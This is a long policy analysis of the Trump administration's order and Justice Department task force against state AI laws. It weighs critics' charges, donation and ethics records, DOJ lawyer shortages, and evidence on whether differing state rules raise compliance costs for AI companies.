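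It was much less certain that state laws would fall. Several critics pointed out that the order repealed nothing. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) mocked headlines that said Trump had blocked the laws. Pat Garofalo said in *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), a press release from the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, that an executive order "can't wipe out enacted state laws". Nesbit predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", but ended by telling readers that they were on their own. These claims conflict, because if the courts block the order, the state laws and their protections remain in force.

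The NYU center suggested that the order could do damage without a court victory by creating a "legal limbo" in which companies can treat state safeguards as optional and stall. Baker Botts, however, was telling clients to keep complying. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Order Will Lead to GC Headaches and Legal Uncertainty* (2025) predicted trouble for general counsels, companies' chief lawyers. The NYU center thought the uncertainty would favor the dominant AI firms, which can pay for large legal teams. That works against Sacks's argument about start-ups, since small companies may also suffer most from not knowing which rules will survive.

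Critics also worried about how many laws were at risk. The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, called the leaked draft "a wet kiss for Big Tech firms" but said its effects could reach far beyond them, because a loose definition of AI might cover anything that uses an algorithm. David Dayen, the magazine's executive editor, expected companies in every industry to ask the administration to treat the laws they dislike as AI laws. Common Dreams mentioned bills that would bar landlords from setting rents with AI algorithms. Such bills are as much housing law as AI law. Dayen is right that the term can be applied broadly, but doing so only increases the number of laws the task force may challenge and does not help the department win in court.

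Supporters answered that Washington would fill the gap. They could point to the planned federal framework, existing laws, and Sacks's promise to leave child safety alone. From November 2026 they could also point to the department's second task force, on AI misuse, which Dille described as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force. The task force can punish people who break existing laws, but it cannot make a developer write a safety protocol, as California and New York can.

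Sacks's promise also looked less reassuring by August 2026. *Trump's DOJ Is Fighting for AI's Right to Undress You*, in the partisan newsletter AlterNet America (2026), reported that the department had sided with Elon Musk against Minnesota's ban on AI-generated nude images. The department could deny that it had broken the promise, because the ban protects adults as well as children.

### Intimidation

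Nesbit argued that the administration did not need to win. He wrote that its goal was "to create a chilling effect now", frightening governors and attorneys general into silence while the AI industry secured its position. The NYU center also warned of "regulatory chilling", and the American Economic Liberties Project used the word "bully" in the title of its piece.

A legislator considering an AI bill has to weigh its benefits against the cost of defending it in court and the possible loss of federal broadband money. Even a weak lawsuit can use up a state's time and money long before a judge rules, so the legislator may decide that the bill can wait a year. If so, nobody files a case, and no court decides whether the threat had any legal basis.

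This is the most serious of the five charges because it can be true even if the task force is wrong about the law and does little. It also conflicts with the complaint about resources. If threats are enough, the department can frighten 50 legislatures with a handful of lawyers and divert almost no staff time from other work.

In the Tech Oversight Project's December statement, Haworth predicted that blue states would keep passing AI laws while red states, many of which already had strong ones, would fall behind. This is plausible, since a Republican governor has more to lose from a fight with Trump than a Democratic one, who may gain from it. It would still be a strange result for an order that its defenders promoted to Republicans as protection from California.

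To show that the task force intimidated states, critics would need to identify bills that legislators dropped or weakened because of the threat. A year in which a state passed few AI laws is not enough, because AI bills fail for many other reasons. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report from June, found that states were increasingly regulating AI, but with narrower bills than before. Levy attributed the change to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills that they thought were too hard on the industry. Some of the caution that critics blame on Trump may therefore have come from within the states.

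Supporters can reply on principle that if the department threatens to sue only over unconstitutional laws, it deters only laws that states had no right to pass, and Sacks did say that it would be selective. But a lawful state rule can still conflict with Trump's policy, and that conflict makes it a target. Some supporters would not make this argument. Strain, who was glad to see the White House lobby against state bills, would presumably count some intimidation of states as a success.

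### The aim and the method

Some of the most quotable objections concern only the method. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said of the leaked draft that the president cannot preempt state laws by executive order, "full stop". Hall was correct, but his point does not undermine the signed order, which relies on lawsuits instead. Nesbit similarly wrote that Trump "does not have the authority to do this", but a president may tell the Justice Department to bring a lawsuit, even if the case is weak.

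According to the NYU center, Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, said that federal agencies cannot challenge lawfully enacted state regulations without an explicit mandate from Congress. That seems too strong as a general rule. The Justice Department sued Arizona over its immigration law in 2010, and the Supreme Court struck down most of the disputed provisions. The better objection is that the department could rely on a large body of federal immigration law in that case, but there is almost no federal law on AI for it to rely on now.

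Of the critics who objected only to the method, Mehta made the fullest case. He called preemption "a worthwhile goal" and expected conflicting state laws to become a bigger problem, citing the burden that state privacy and data breach laws already place on small businesses and start-ups. But he found little evidence that state laws were slowing AI development, so he saw no need to attack them before a federal replacement existed. He doubted that one would come soon, because Congress had worked on a general privacy law for more than 20 years without passing one.

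Mehta also argued that the order would undermine the administration's own goals. Americans who distrust AI will be slower to use it, he wrote, and overriding their states' protections gives them another reason for distrust while China is investing heavily in adoption. He argued that the order also weakens American diplomacy. American companies would benefit from common rules across countries, but Washington cannot credibly ask other governments for them while it has none of its own. The first argument needs more support than Mehta gave it, because few people consider their state's AI laws when deciding whether to use a chatbot. The second is harder to rebut. Mehta wanted the administration to delay its plans, learn from what states had tried, and offer Congress a proposal that combined preemption with actual rules. Those rules would build on widely supported practices such as model cards,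 the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits.

A good federal statute would satisfy Mehta but not Hall or Demand Progress. Hall said Congress should "continue to reject" preemption, and Demand Progress had led more than 250 organizations in urging Congress not to pass it. Weissman objected to the aim most directly. He said there was "zero evidence" that state rules impede innovation, a stronger claim than Mehta's "little evidence". He also said the rules were steering innovation in better directions, but offered no evidence for this.

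Chuck Hagel, a Republican former senator who served as Barack Obama's defense secretary, also defended the state laws on their merits. According to The Week's summary of his article in The Atlantic, Hagel accepted that China is a threat and concluded that state regulation is the best defense. He argued that without laws against AI phishing or deepfakes of public officials, the country offers "soft targets" to foreign governments that want to distort elections and erode trust. His argument usefully corrects supporters of the task force who treat every rule as helping China. But a state ban will not deter a hacker in China, so the argument works only where the law makes American companies build tools that are harder to abuse.

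### Critics on the right

Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist who now hosts a podcast, is much closer to Trump's base than Hagel, an unusual Republican, but he was just as hostile. The Week quotes him as saying that Sacks had "completely misled" Trump into backing an "AI amnesty". This version of the donor charge blames the adviser instead of the president, which lets Bannon's audience oppose the policy without opposing Trump. It is hard to believe that Trump was misled, since he asked Congress for the same thing and then defended the order in his own posts.

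Valerie Hudson, writing in Utah's Deseret News, based her objection on experience with social media. She argued that red-state voters saw what unregulated platforms did to their children and will not again let anyone put the "pecuniary interests" of billionaires above people's lives. Her argument depends on AI resembling social media closely enough that waiting for Congress would repeat the mistake, and it does not require proof that Sacks or Trump acted corruptly. The resemblance is strong for chatbots that talk to children but weaker for hiring software.

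Other conservatives worried that the alliance with technology investors would hurt the party. The NYU center quoted one who told The Washington Post that it felt like Trump had traded "millions of votes across the country" for thousands in places Republicans will never win. The center saw a possible alliance between these populists and progressives who distrust corporate power, since both were "identifying the same policy failure". Tina Nguyen of The Verge called outrage at the order one of the few things the two parties could agree on.

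The critics agreed in opposing the task force but disagreed about which AI laws states should have. Many progressives wanted to keep laws like Colorado's, some Republican states wanted laws against political bias in AI, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, also a critic from the right, wanted neither. Together they can defend the states' power to legislate, but they would have trouble agreeing on a single bill for the states to pass.

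## Records of donations, access and staffing

Election filings, ethics papers and budget documents are relevant to two of the critics' charges: that the December order rewarded Trump's donors, and that the task force takes government lawyers away from other work. These records contain plenty of information about the first charge but very little about the second.

### Money given to Trump

Technology companies and their executives gave money to Trump's inaugural committee before he signed the order. The committee reported in April 2025 that it had raised about $239 million, a record. Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million each, together about 2% of the total. Some companies give to whoever wins. Google gave about a third as much to Joe Biden's inauguration in 2021.

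In October 2025 the White House published a list of donors to the ballroom. It included Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir but gave no amounts. A court filing shows that YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, agreed in September to put $22 million toward the ballroom to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Because it settled a lawsuit, the payment was not quite a donation, though a critic could reasonably find it more troubling than one. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, which led the lobbying for the order along with Google, were not on the list.

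Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna made the gift that best fits the charge. In September 2025 they gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, about three months before he signed the order. Trump had already called for a single federal standard to override state AI laws in a July 23 speech, so the gift cannot have given him the idea, but it could have encouraged him to act on it.

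Elon Musk spent far more, over $250 million, to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and the department later joined a lawsuit by his company xAI. His case fits the critics' argument poorly, however, because he publicly fell out with Trump in June 2025 and was not among those reported to have led the lobbying for the order.

### Leading the Future

The largest sums went to Leading the Future, the super PAC that Stan criticized for trying to move AI regulation out of the states. It started in August 2025, weeks after the Senate voted down the moratorium. Fortune (2025) reported that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz were backing it and that it planned to put $100 million into federal and state races. Fortune also reported that its position on regulation would match Sacks's. It would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry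 back. Its first named opponent was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

Leading the Future's year-end filing with the Federal Election Commission shows that it raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives $50.8 million for the group and its affiliates together. The often-cited figure of $125 million comes from the group's own news release, which it gave first to Axios. The difference may be pledges, or money held by Build American AI, the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to disclose its donors, as the campaign finance tracker Citation Needed points out. The figure of about $50 million is better for comparing political spending on the two sides because the public can trace that money.

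Nearly all of the traceable money came from four people. By March 31, 2026, the group had raised $75.54 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each, the Brockmans $12.5 million each, and everyone else about half a million dollars combined. In April the network said it had raised more than $140 million in all, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

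This money shows how much a few investors and executives care about who writes AI law. It is much weaker evidence that they bought the December order, because Leading the Future concentrates on elections for Congress and state office, and Trump does not need its help to sign an order. If anything, a donor sure that the task force would succeed would have less reason to spend tens of millions on electing a friendly Congress.

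Leading the Future also spends on Democrats. In the second quarter of 2026, it gave $10 million each to Think Big, its affiliate for Democratic candidates, and American Mission, its Republican counterpart, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It endorsed five House Democrats that spring, and a coalition led by the Tech Oversight Project urged them to disavow the super PAC, as Benzinga reported. Horowitz has also given to both sides. After backing Trump, he told his staff in October 2024 that he would donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris. This pattern looks more like an effort to win goodwill from anyone who might vote on AI than loyalty to one president, so "Trump's donors" is an incomplete description of the people funding this campaign.

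### Money for regulation

The other side also receives AI money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards and works with both parties. The company said there were "few organized efforts" to mobilize people who understood what was at stake, while "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing such efforts, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

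By June 30, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group's organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PAC attacks on candidates who favor regulation. None of the new money had come from Anthropic, but the company gave another $20 million three weeks later. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts pay for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence any candidate's election.

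The organization also has ties to three super PACs. One of them, Public First PAC, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees. Most of the $80 million is harder to trace because this kind of nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Outsiders can therefore only partly check the totals that both sides announce.

Anthropic also has a financial stake. It sells advanced models and publicly supported California's SB 53, and a company may gain from rules that it already follows but its rivals do not. Critics who treat investors' donations as proof of bad faith should apply the same standard to both Anthropic and the investors, or to neither.

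While officials were writing Trump's order, nearly all of the industry's large political funding supported overriding state laws. Public First Action received its first $20 million from Anthropic two months after he signed it. The later funding may affect what Congress does next, but it came too late to offset the pressure on the White House in 2025.

### David Sacks's investments and waivers

Sacks worked for the White House as a "special government employee", a temporary adviser who may keep a private job but may serve no more than 130 days a year. Private employers may pay such advisers even for time spent on government work. Sacks took no government salary, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). In September 2025 a group of Democratic lawmakers asked whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit, according to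 Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025).

Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. He also sold AI-related holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2025).

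Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can waive the rule if an official's financial interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect their work. Sacks received two such waivers, one for crypto and one for AI. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his assets in those fields, and his remaining interests met this test.

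The crypto waiver shows how lenient the test can be for a rich official. According to a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee, the waiver listed his private stakes in digital asset companies as under 3.8% of his investments. In a $100 million portfolio, 3.8% would be $3.8 million, which most people would consider a substantial interest.

The Times counted 708 technology investments in David Sacks's disclosures, including 449 in AI companies that it said his policies could help. The filings do not give the remaining value of his AI and crypto holdings or the dates he sold the others, according to TechCrunch's *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, described his waivers as "sham ethics waivers" that lacked a rigorous analysis. Sacks rejected the Times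 article.

The figure of 449 is less damning than it sounds, because many companies now describe themselves as AI companies and not all of them had much to lose from the state laws in dispute. Sacks had a real interest in the general direction of policy, but outsiders cannot tell how much money the December order might make or save him. Publishing the values and sale dates of his holdings would answer much of that question, and the administration could have asked him to do so.

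The evidence of Sacks's part in the order is stronger. He defended the order publicly, and it gave his post a role. The leaked draft also contained the phrase "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", and a month before the leak Sacks had accused Anthropic on social media of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Either Sacks helped write the draft or someone who shared his views and vocabulary did. The phrase does not appear in the signed order, so he may not have had final say over the text.

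### What would prove the donor charge

These records show that people with money at stake had access to the White House and that some donated at times that suited their interests. They do not show that a donation caused the order. More filings would not help much, because the filings would look nearly the same if Trump had never needed persuading.

The clearest evidence that donations influenced the order would be a message linking the two. A draft showing that a donor's lawyers supplied the text would at least prove unusual influence. Testimony that Trump had opposed overriding state laws until a donor changed his mind would also support the charge, though his speech in July 2025 makes this unlikely. Internal memos showing that officials had settled on the plan before the lobbying began could count against it.

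White House papers are closed to public requests until five years after a president leaves office, but Congress can ask for them sooner. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms (CBS News, *Top lawyer in Justice Department's Civil Division*, 2026), so their committees can issue subpoenas from January. The White House would probably claim executive privilege over its own papers, but that claim is weaker for emails that companies sent each other.

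For now, the records bear out only the weaker version of the charge, that investors in the industry helped shape the policy.

### What the department has disclosed about its lawyers

The complaint about diverted lawyers should be easier to test, since that requires only a count of people and hours. But the Department of Justice gave no budget, headcount or case list in its January memo, and its later budget documents do not provide this information either.

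The Department of Justice's *Civil Division FY 2027 Budget* (2026) was published two months after the task force's launch and does not mention it. The only new program money is for lawsuits over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, and the only passage about AI concerns software for reviewing documents. AI cases would naturally fit in the division's new section that sues states for obstructing federal policy, but the description of that section's work lists immigration and energy, not AI. The department's *Justice Operations, Management, and Accountability FY 2027 Performance Budget* has no line for the task force either in its request for the leadership offices, which also supply members.

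The task force is more likely missing from the budget because it relies on existing staff, as the memo implied, than because it is small. The Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Summary of Changes by Organization* has a separate line for a sextortion program with only two lawyers. The budget does not show how much of the existing staff's time the task force takes.

### A department short of lawyers

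The department was losing lawyers well before Bondi created the task force. Fields's *By the Numbers*, an analysis of federal personnel data, reports that the department had 12,955 lawyers at the end of 2024 and that about 3,402 had departed by January 2026. Hiring replaced some of them, and the law firm Steptoe put the net loss by March 2026 at almost 2,700, or 21%. This was similar to the loss across the government as a whole, which lost about one in five of its lawyers over the same period, according to a New York Times analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

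Some parts of the Civil Division, the only litigating division that the January memo names, fared worse. By July 2025, 69 of the roughly 110 lawyers in its Federal Programs Branch, which defends the president's policies in court, had left since Trump's election or said they would, according to a Reuters report in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Two-thirds of the DOJ unit defending Trump policies in court have quit* (2025). They included at least 10 of the branch's 23 supervisors, though the department said it was hiring to keep up, New India Abroad reported.

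The division's immigration office shrank from about 320 lawyers at the start of Trump's second term to 243 in August 2026, while its caseload rose from roughly 7,700 to nearly 9,500, according to Kika's *Trump DOJ is buckling as caseloads explode while staffing withers*. Cases per lawyer rose from about 24 to 39.

Fields also writes that the whole Civil Division has lost over 40% of its lawyers, but this seems to be a mistake. The court filing behind the figure, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump's crusade in chaos as experienced DOJ lawyers abandon ship*, refers to "the Appellate Section" and counts temporary transfers as well as resignations and retirements. No published figure gives the division's total loss.

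The division has shown other signs of strain. In May 2026 it was offering "well-qualified" trial lawyers $25,000 to join, according to AlterNet's *DOJ is so desperate for lawyers that they're offering cash*. Its head, Brett Shumate, resigned on November 9. The administration contributed to the shortage. Its 2026 budget request sought to cut 129 of the division's lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Legal Delays Slow Environmental Cases and Frustrate Lawyers*. The next year it asked for 103 more lawyers.

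Most of the staff losses came before the task force, so it cannot have caused them. But the shortage makes each lawyer the task force uses a greater loss to the rest of the department.

### What 5, 10 or 20 lawyers would mean

The Civil Division has 1,063 authorized posts for lawyers in 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*. Ten lawyers working full-time on AI cases would fill 0.9% of those posts.

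That figure is probably too low, because authorized posts include empty ones. In 2025 the division had 1,485 positions but used the equivalent of 1,130 full-time staff of all kinds. If a quarter of the lawyers' posts are also empty, ten people are 1.3% of the lawyers at work.

The burden would also fall unevenly. In about 78% of the division's cases, the government is being sued and must respond on the court's schedule. Managers can more easily delay the other 22%, which includes suits over fraud against the government and dangerous products. If lawyers are divided in the same proportions as cases, which is only a guess, about 234 work on these more easily delayed cases. The table also shows the effect of drawing the whole team from the Federal Programs Branch at its former size of about 110 lawyers.

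| Full-time lawyers on AI cases | Share of the division's 1,063 posts | Share of about 234 doing non-defensive work | Share of a branch of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 8.5% | 18.2% |

The work that lawyers leave behind to join the task force could matter much more than their salaries. The department budgets $266,000 a year for a new Civil Division lawyer, so 20 of them would cost about $5.3 million, or 1.3% of the division's 2026 budget. The division has 29 lawyers handling 3,711 Camp Lejeune lawsuits, and says they have been unable to meet all of the court's original deadlines. Losing ten of them would seriously harm sick veterans waiting for compensation, though a less busy office might manage with ten fewer lawyers.

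These team sizes are all hypothetical. The real team may have fewer than five members, since the department can join suits that companies have already prepared, and some members come from outside the Civil Division. If other cases suffer, AI work is not the obvious cause. In *They Just Passed the Bar. Now They're Federal Prosecutors*, McSwane and Rebala (2026) found that the department was focusing more on immigration and less on fraud and drug cases in key districts. Their finding concerns prosecutors' offices, but the Civil Division's immigration caseload has also grown.

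The department has not published enough to measure how far the task force has diverted lawyers from other work. Personnel data will not help outsiders much, because the government redacts the identities of Justice Department staff, as McSwane and Rebala note. Lawyers sign their court filings, so critics could count the names on the AI cases, but the names would not show how long each lawyer spent on a brief or what they would otherwise have been doing. Finding that out would require time records and a list of the cases that task force members handed over or put off, which Congress could request. Until someone obtains those records, critics can fairly say that an understaffed department chose to take on extra work, but not that the public has lost any particular case because of it.

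## Whether differing state laws harm innovation

The patchwork argument depends on the claims that companies face many different state rules on AI and that the differences slow innovation. The first claim is only partly true, because few state AI laws put duties on a typical AI developer. The second is mostly untested, because the studies that supporters cite estimate what a strict rule would cost, and hardly any estimate the extra cost of rules that differ from state to state.

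### Bills, laws and duties

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 144 of them, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The firm sorted the new laws by what they do:

| What the law does | Laws passed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 |
| Sets specific duties for private companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
| Sets no duties (for example, creates a study group) | 27 |
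| Sets duties only for public bodies | 22 |

Legislators therefore introduced about 43 bills for every law that set specific duties for AI companies or their business customers. Most of those 28 laws cover a single profession or use. The deepfake laws mostly target whoever makes or spreads the images, but some, like Minnesota's, also apply to the company that supplies the tool.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, reached a similar result with a narrower search. Its report *The State of State AI* covers 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Legislatures had passed 20 of them. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which defines the field more loosely, counted 589 private-sector AI bills that year, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026).

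*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 159 AI laws in 46 states for all of 2025. Early 2026 reports often said that 38 states had acted on AI that year, but that NCSL figure, which Built In repeats, covers only the first half of 2025.

Legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C. had introduced over 800 AI bills by March 20, 2026, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). By July 1, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, down from 121 laws in 39 states at the same point in 2025. Brennen does not classify the 109 laws by whom they regulate, but they include 14 on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI.

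On December 1, a technology trade association warned of "increasingly fragmented requirements" but did not estimate their cost (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). The warning could still be right even though there are few binding laws, because one broad law can cost more than dozens of narrow ones. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, would have covered most employers in the state that used AI to hire people.

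### The $16,000 estimate

In November 2025, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that new California rules would cost small businesses there "nearly $16,000" a year. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) repeated the figure two months later.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* puts the ongoing cost of the rules for a small business at $15,831 a year, down from $19,317 before the agency narrowed them. The agency wrote the rules itself, so the state paid for the estimate. Agency staff estimated how many hours each duty would take and how many companies would have to do the work, then priced the hours, which is a sensible way to estimate the cost of paperwork.

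But most of the package's cost has little to do with AI. Annual cybersecurity audits account for 71% of it, and the rules on automated decisions for 9%. The agency expects only about a tenth of the covered businesses to fall under the automated-decision rules.

Few small businesses fall under any of the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that they cover between 6,915 and 27,659 small businesses. The state has about four million. Crenshaw and Richards warned that a local coffee shop owner would "think twice" about using AI to expand into other states, but very few coffee shops would need one of the audits that the rules require. According to JD Supra's *California's 2026 CCPA Regulations*, the audits apply to companies that earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, or that have over $25 million in revenue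 and handle data on at least 250,000 consumers (50,000 if the data is sensitive).

The estimate may be too low for the businesses that do have to comply. A critique published by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the agency's 2024 draft left out expenses that add 30% or more to hourly wages. It also said that the effects on productivity would be larger and that the agency had not properly counted them.

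Supporters who quote the $16,000 leave out the agency's estimate, from the same analysis, that the rules would bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years and cost $4.8 billion. They are right not to rely on that estimate. Nearly all of the benefit comes from cybercrime that the rules would supposedly prevent, including $111 billion in the tenth year. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI nationwide totaled $16.6 billion in 2024. Many losses go unreported, but it is hard to believe that audits in one state could prevent almost seven times the reported national total.

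The Fortune piece also says that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of an AI system, citing "industry estimates". The figure matches one in a 2021 study for the European Commission on the EU's planned AI Act. The study's figure was for high-risk systems at companies with none of the required controls in place, so it is a poor guide to the costs of an ordinary American start-up.

### The 40,000 jobs in Colorado

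Crenshaw and Richards also cited a projection that Colorado's 2024 law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030. The projection comes from *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report by the Common Sense Institute. Business and community leaders founded the institute, which calls itself a "leading voice for free enterprise". The report's opening pages list no outside funder.

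The authors used REMI, a commercial model of regional economies, to estimate how a 1% increase in production costs in six industries (finance, housing, healthcare, education, insurance and legal services) would affect prices, investment and hiring. Healthcare, housing and finance account for most of the projected job losses.

The 1% figure is an assumption. Young and colleagues said they chose it because data were scarce and they considered it conservative, and to show that "even a minimal cost burden" could do serious damage. But it may not be minimal. They separately estimated that complying with the law in hiring and other personnel decisions would cost Colorado employers up to $99.4 million a year, and used the model to project that this would lead to 1,480 lost jobs in 2030. The headline estimate of job losses is 27 times as high. If job losses in the model are roughly proportional to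 costs, the 1% assumption amounts to about $2.7 billion a year.

California's regulator expects its whole package, including the cybersecurity audits, to cost about $480 million a year in a state with over six times as many people as Colorado. The comparison is rough, partly because the 1% figure is meant to include productivity lost when companies use less AI. Still, anyone who cites the 40,000 jobs needs a reason to think Colorado's law would have cost that much.

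In June 2026, the Colorado Chamber (2026) used two other figures, 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion of GDP. These match the same report's even weaker estimate for the technology sector. That estimate starts from a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. They found that the average amount raised in a European venture capital deal fell by 39.6% after the law took effect. The report applied that drop to venture investment in Colorado, which gave 764 lost jobs. It then applied a 40% cut to the growth of the state's entire technology sector, which gave 30,359. The venture capital study does not support that second step, because most of the sector's output does not depend on this year's venture deals.

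The report mostly leaves out effects on consumers, including any benefit to people a biased system would have denied a job or loan. Nobody can check its projections against actual results, because Colorado rewrote the law before it took effect.

A bigger problem for the patchwork argument is that Young and colleagues modeled one law in one state, so their job figures do not measure the effect of differences between states. The U.S. Chamber then scaled the results up to the whole country. It estimated that Colorado's requirements, applied nationwide, could eliminate 92,000 jobs, or up to 713,000 if productivity fell by 1%. (The Chamber described the 1% as the institute's projection, but the institute had taken it as an assumption from a Florida think tank.) If every state had Colorado's rules, there would be no patchwork, so the Chamber had estimated the job losses from a strict national standard.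 Its article asked Congress for a national standard, and it wanted a lighter one, but the benefit would then come from the rules being lighter rather than uniform.

### One start-up in five states

To distinguish the cost of a rule from the cost of differences between rules, suppose a start-up supplies temporary workers in five states and uses AI to choose them. Each state requires a risk assessment and safeguards for automated decisions, as demanding as those in California's draft rules. These requirements are stricter than the law in most states today.

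California estimated that a company would need 120 hours for its first risk assessment and 360 hours to comply with the automated-decision rules, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*. Another version of that analysis, *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S*, reports that the state assumed a software developer costs $91.14 an hour and that later years cost 15% to 30% as much as the first. At $91.14 an hour, the combined 480 hours would cost about $44,000.

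| How the five states' duties fit together | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Full overlap: one set of documents satisfies all five | $44,000 | $7,000–$13,000 |
| Partial overlap: each extra state needs half the work again | $131,000 | $20,000–$39,000 |
| No overlap: the start-up repeats all the work five times | $219,000 | $33,000–$66,000 |
| No overlap, but three states exempt the start-up | $87,000 | $13,000–$26,000 |

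The added cost of the patchwork is each row's figure minus the first row's. With no overlap between the laws, it is $175,000 in the first year, which is enough to pay an engineer and is a serious expense for a young company. With full overlap, it is zero. The start-up would still have to spend the first $44,000 under a federal law as strict as California's, so an exemption from each of the five state laws would save it more than one uniform law would. The number of bills the five legislatures considered does not affect these figures.

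The hours are uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute's analysis also includes estimates from three chatbots told to act as compliance officers. Claude and Grok gave 850 to 1,310 hours for the two duties combined, which would roughly double or triple every row, while ChatGPT gave 170 to 550. These estimates are weak evidence about real companies, but they suggest that an official estimate could be well off. Lawyers also charge much more than $91 an hour.

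### How much the laws overlap

The largest AI developers face state laws that overlap heavily. The *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) notes that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53. Some differences remain, such as the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and generally 15 days in California, but a company that meets the shorter deadline also meets the longer one.

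The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing requirements for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But Illinois added yearly audits by outside firms. If each state that copies a law also adds a duty, the total cost of compliance can keep rising even as the laws converge.

Chatbot laws are more mixed. Brennen found that most of the 14 passed by July 2026 build on the ones California and New York enacted in 2025, with measures against self-harm and warnings that the chatbot is not human. But Republican-backed bills were more likely to require strong age checks and parental oversight. A company might need to build an age-verification system for only some states, which costs more than filing another form. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), which covers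 bills as well as laws, calls the landscape "increasingly fragmented".

Supporters' best example is hiring software. According to the Fortune piece, a tool that meets California's requirements for bias testing and four years of records would also have needed Colorado's impact assessment and New York City's independent bias audit, with different definitions in each place. New York City's audit is harder to combine with the others because the company needs an outside auditor. But a city ordinance requires that audit, so even 50 identical state laws would not guarantee a single set of rules.

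States can also reduce duplication without Congress. California's final rules let a company reuse a risk assessment it prepared for another state's law, provided it adds whatever is missing. The California Privacy Protection Agency cites Colorado's privacy law as an example, saying the two states' requirements "overlap significantly". It also matched Colorado's 30-day deadline for submitting an assessment on request. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) had similarly asked California to accept equivalent cybersecurity audits done for other jurisdictions. That request makes sense only if much of the compliance cost depends on how much the requirements overlap.

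### Which companies the laws spare

The heaviest duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply only to developers that have over $500 million in annual revenue and train the models that require the most computing power, so they cover almost no start-ups. Colorado's 2024 law would have excused many employers with fewer than 50 workers from its requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programs. MultiState notes that Texas legislators removed many of the duties on private companies from their 2025 law before passing it.

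If the staffing start-up worked in the five states whose laws are most disputed, it would probably pay far less than the table's $219,000, and perhaps less than $44,000. California's privacy rules might not apply to it, and the Texas and Utah laws would require little paperwork.

Exemptions do not remove the burden completely. A large employer that has to assess its hiring software will ask the start-up that sells it for test results and documentation, however small the start-up is. A company close to a threshold also has a reason to stay below it. Both effects come from how each law is written, so a federal law with the same thresholds would have them too.

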